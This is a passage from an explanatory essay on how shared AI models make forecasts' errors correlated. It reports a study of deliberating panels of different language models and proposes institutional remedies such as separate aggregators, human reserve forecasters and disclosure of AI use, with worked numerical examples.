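The remaining option for AI panels is to use different models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* compared groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with groups of three copies of one model. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, and forecast again. The study scored each group's median forecast by log loss, where lower is better. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

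| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups made of copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have remained significant after the usual correction for running four tests. Still, the pattern fits other evidence, such as Aitchison and colleagues' finding that models with different errors make better teams.

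The information used may explain why the study seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose identical models benefited from different documents on FutureX. The deliberation study gave models short summaries of comments by Metaculus users, and giving them more of this information didn't significantly improve their forecasts even before they deliberated, so dividing it among them was unlikely to help much.

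Deliberation between different models is meant to reduce the errors they share. It requires every model to forecast a second time, and it may make the best model's forecasts less accurate. If one of three models is much more accurate than the others, taking the median will often discard its forecast. A developer who knows which model is best can give it more weight, but identifying the best model takes a long record of resolved questions.

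### What institutions can do

These methods all work within one group or system, so they don't stop a hundred importers from using the same finished forecast. One remedy is for several organisations to run separate aggregators that don't use one another's forecasts. Unlike the local aggregators that might reduce the harm from retraining, these would all answer the same questions.

Suppose one service is badly wrong about the harvest in 10% of years and another in 14%, independently. If all hundred importers use the better service, they are all wrong in one year out of ten, an average of ten wrong importers per year. If half of them switch to the other service, the average rises to twelve, but all hundred are wrong in only 1.4% of years. If the harm grows with the square of the number of mistaken importers, the switch reduces average harm by a third. If the correlation between the services'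 errors is above about 0.63, everyone should use the better service instead. The errors of two services that build their forecasts on the same AI model could easily be more correlated than that.

Each importer would still rather use the better service, so the split won't happen by itself. A regulator could require the split. Alternatively, each importer could average the two services' forecasts, which usually improves individual accuracy but makes all the importers depend on the same number again.

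An institution could also keep a reserve of forecasters who work without AI and don't see published forecasts until they have recorded their own. This protects against errors that AI models share and ensures that somebody continues to gather evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then, though Wilson's later results for summer 2026 showed a statistical tie. The reserve can be useful even if it is less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI forecast has an error variance of 4 and the reserve's forecast has one of 6. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the best combination gives the reserve a weight of 0.36 and has an error variance of 3.1. If they correlate at 0.8, because both rely on the same news reports, the reserve adds almost nothing.

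Giving the reserve too much weight could make the combined forecast worse than the shared one. If the reserve's variance were 16 and its correlation with the shared forecast were 0.3, averaging the two equally would raise the variance from 4 to 6.2. At the right weight, about 0.1, the reserve would still help slightly, and the main cost would be salaries. An institution therefore has to score the reserve's forecasts separately for long enough to learn how much weight they deserve.

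The easiest measure is to publish how each forecast was made, including which AI models and published forecasts the forecaster consulted. This helps organisers avoid double-counting. Suppose seven of ten equally accurate forecasters used the same AI model, so their errors correlate at 0.8, while the other three worked independently. A simple average of all ten is as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent forecasts. If the organiser knows which seven used the model, they can average those first and count the result as one forecast alongside the other three. This raises the equivalent number of independent forecasts to 4.2.

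Counting the model's users as one forecast would be a mistake if the model was much better than the people working without it. If its users had a quarter of the others' error variance, this would raise the variance of the average by about half compared with treating all ten equally. The organiser could also use the records to compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the model. But the records depend on honest answers, and a forecaster who reads a 60% forecast in a newspaper may not know that an AI system produced it.
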